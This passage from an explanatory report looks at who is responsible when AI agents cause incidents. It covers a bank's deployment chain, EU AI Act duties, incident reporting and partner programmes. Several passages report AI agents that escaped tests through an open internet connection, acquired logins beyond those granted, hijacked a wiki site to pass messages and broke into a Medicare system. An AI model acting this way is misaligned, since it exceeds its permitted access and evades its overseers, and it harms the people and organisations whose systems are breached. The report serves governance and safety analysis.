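| Customer | Decides which records and actions the agent needs | Activity in its own systems | Can cancel the agent's logins | Tells regulators and the people affected |

The bank has the final say over access to its records, because it can refuse or cancel a login regardless of what the other three parties have built. But it may not know how much access it has granted, for example if the integrator saved time by connecting the agent through an administrator's account.

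The 2026 cases show several ways this division of responsibility can fail. Anthropic and Irregular both overlooked the open internet connection. Anthropic now says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a good rule for a supplier. A customer following the same rule would check the agent's actual access before the first live task, regardless of what the integrator has documented.

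At OpenAI, the alert on 27 June reached people who could have stopped the test but decided they didn't need to. OpenAI's new rules set out who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A bank could use the same rule, with a named person on duty and a tested way to cancel every login at once. Cancelling the agent's own logins may not be enough if it has found others, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack had.

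Investigating an incident takes more than the bank's own logs. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models and safeguards were active and how an agent's reasoning developed. No single party in the bank's chain would necessarily have all of this information. The bank can log what the agent did in its accounts database, but developers often withhold a model's full reasoning from customers, so the contract would have to require the developer to keep that reasoning and release it after an incident.

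### Articles 25 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides some of these duties between the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Most of the duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. The memo about the manufacturer is probably outside this category because the Act's list refers to natural persons and the borrower is a company. The same agent would probably be high-risk if the bank used it to assess mortgage applicants.

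Article 25 covers changes of role. A customer or integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can divide the duties differently
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

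The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. A bank that buys a general assistant for writing letters and then uses it to score mortgage applicants could become the provider. The original provider would normally have to give the bank information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A bank that ignored such a clause could have a provider's duties but lack the documents needed to fulfil them.

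Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with firms that supply its components, including models. The agreement must specify what information and help the suppliers will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions and put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight. It would also have to monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it had reason to think the system was dangerous, it would have to suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. It would have to report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

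These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to introduce most of them in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect that July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Banks and hospitals that install agents before then will have to rely on contracts and the existing rules for their sectors.

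The Act would also have been a poor fit for most of the 2026 cases. It largely excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers a test that reaches a real company by mistake.

### Who has to report an incident

Developers have so far had a lot of freedom to decide when to tell the people affected. In September, after journalists had reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German site, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and that such incidents needed more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It then promised to share a framework for reporting cyberattacks by escaped agents (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026). OpenAI also emailed the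 agency about the Medicare break-in four weeks after recording it. Together, the two cases are good evidence that voluntary reporting can be slow.

Australia plans to make reporting compulsory. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case, and it wants a dedicated regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm, and companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. None of this is in force. The review sets no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*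 (2026).

Criminal law often depends on what somebody intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would instead depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions. Legislators would still have to decide which company in the chain it applied to. If an integrator gave an agent an administrator's login and the agent misused it, the integrator and the model's developer could each argue that the other should have prevented the harm.

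Without waiting for the law, a customer could use its contracts to require each supplier to report a suspected incident to a named person within, say, 24 hours. The Medicare email suggests that naming a person matters too, because OpenAI's message went to a general inbox and the agency needed several more days to confirm the flaw.

### Whether partner programmes reward safe installation

Anthropic's partner tiers depend on certified staff, customers in production and customer stories, none of which measures whether an installation is safe. An integrator that spends an extra month narrowing an agent's permissions gets the same credit, a month later, as one that connects everything with an administrator's login. An integrator that advises a client not to install an agent gets no credit. OpenAI's broader criteria could cover security, but they also include sales.

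Partners are under some indirect pressure to make installations safe. A hospital that has had a data breach is unlikely to appear in a customer story, and a large consultancy has a reputation to protect. But an agent with excessive access may work well for years, and the client might prefer it because it is refused access less often. Anthropic and OpenAI could encourage safety directly by having someone inspect a sample of each partner's installations, and by lowering the tier of a partner that left agents with access they didn't need.

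Partner schemes can also restrict access to a dangerous capability. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users less restricted access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI has said that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the one AISI tested and requires separate verification for cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian report *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

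These restrictions are a safety benefit of dealing with known partners, because a developer can withdraw access from an organisation it has vetted. But they mainly target people who would misuse a model. They wouldn't have prevented the 2026 incidents, in which developers and their evaluators were running the models themselves, and they don't limit what an ordinary bank's agent can do with the bank's own records.

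An organisation approved for looser safeguards may need to strengthen its own controls. AISI's results with the filters off are more relevant to a security firm with that approval than to a bank that uses the public version. A developer could make approval conditional on an isolated network, live monitoring and a named person who can stop the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic found these controls missing or inadequate in their own tests.
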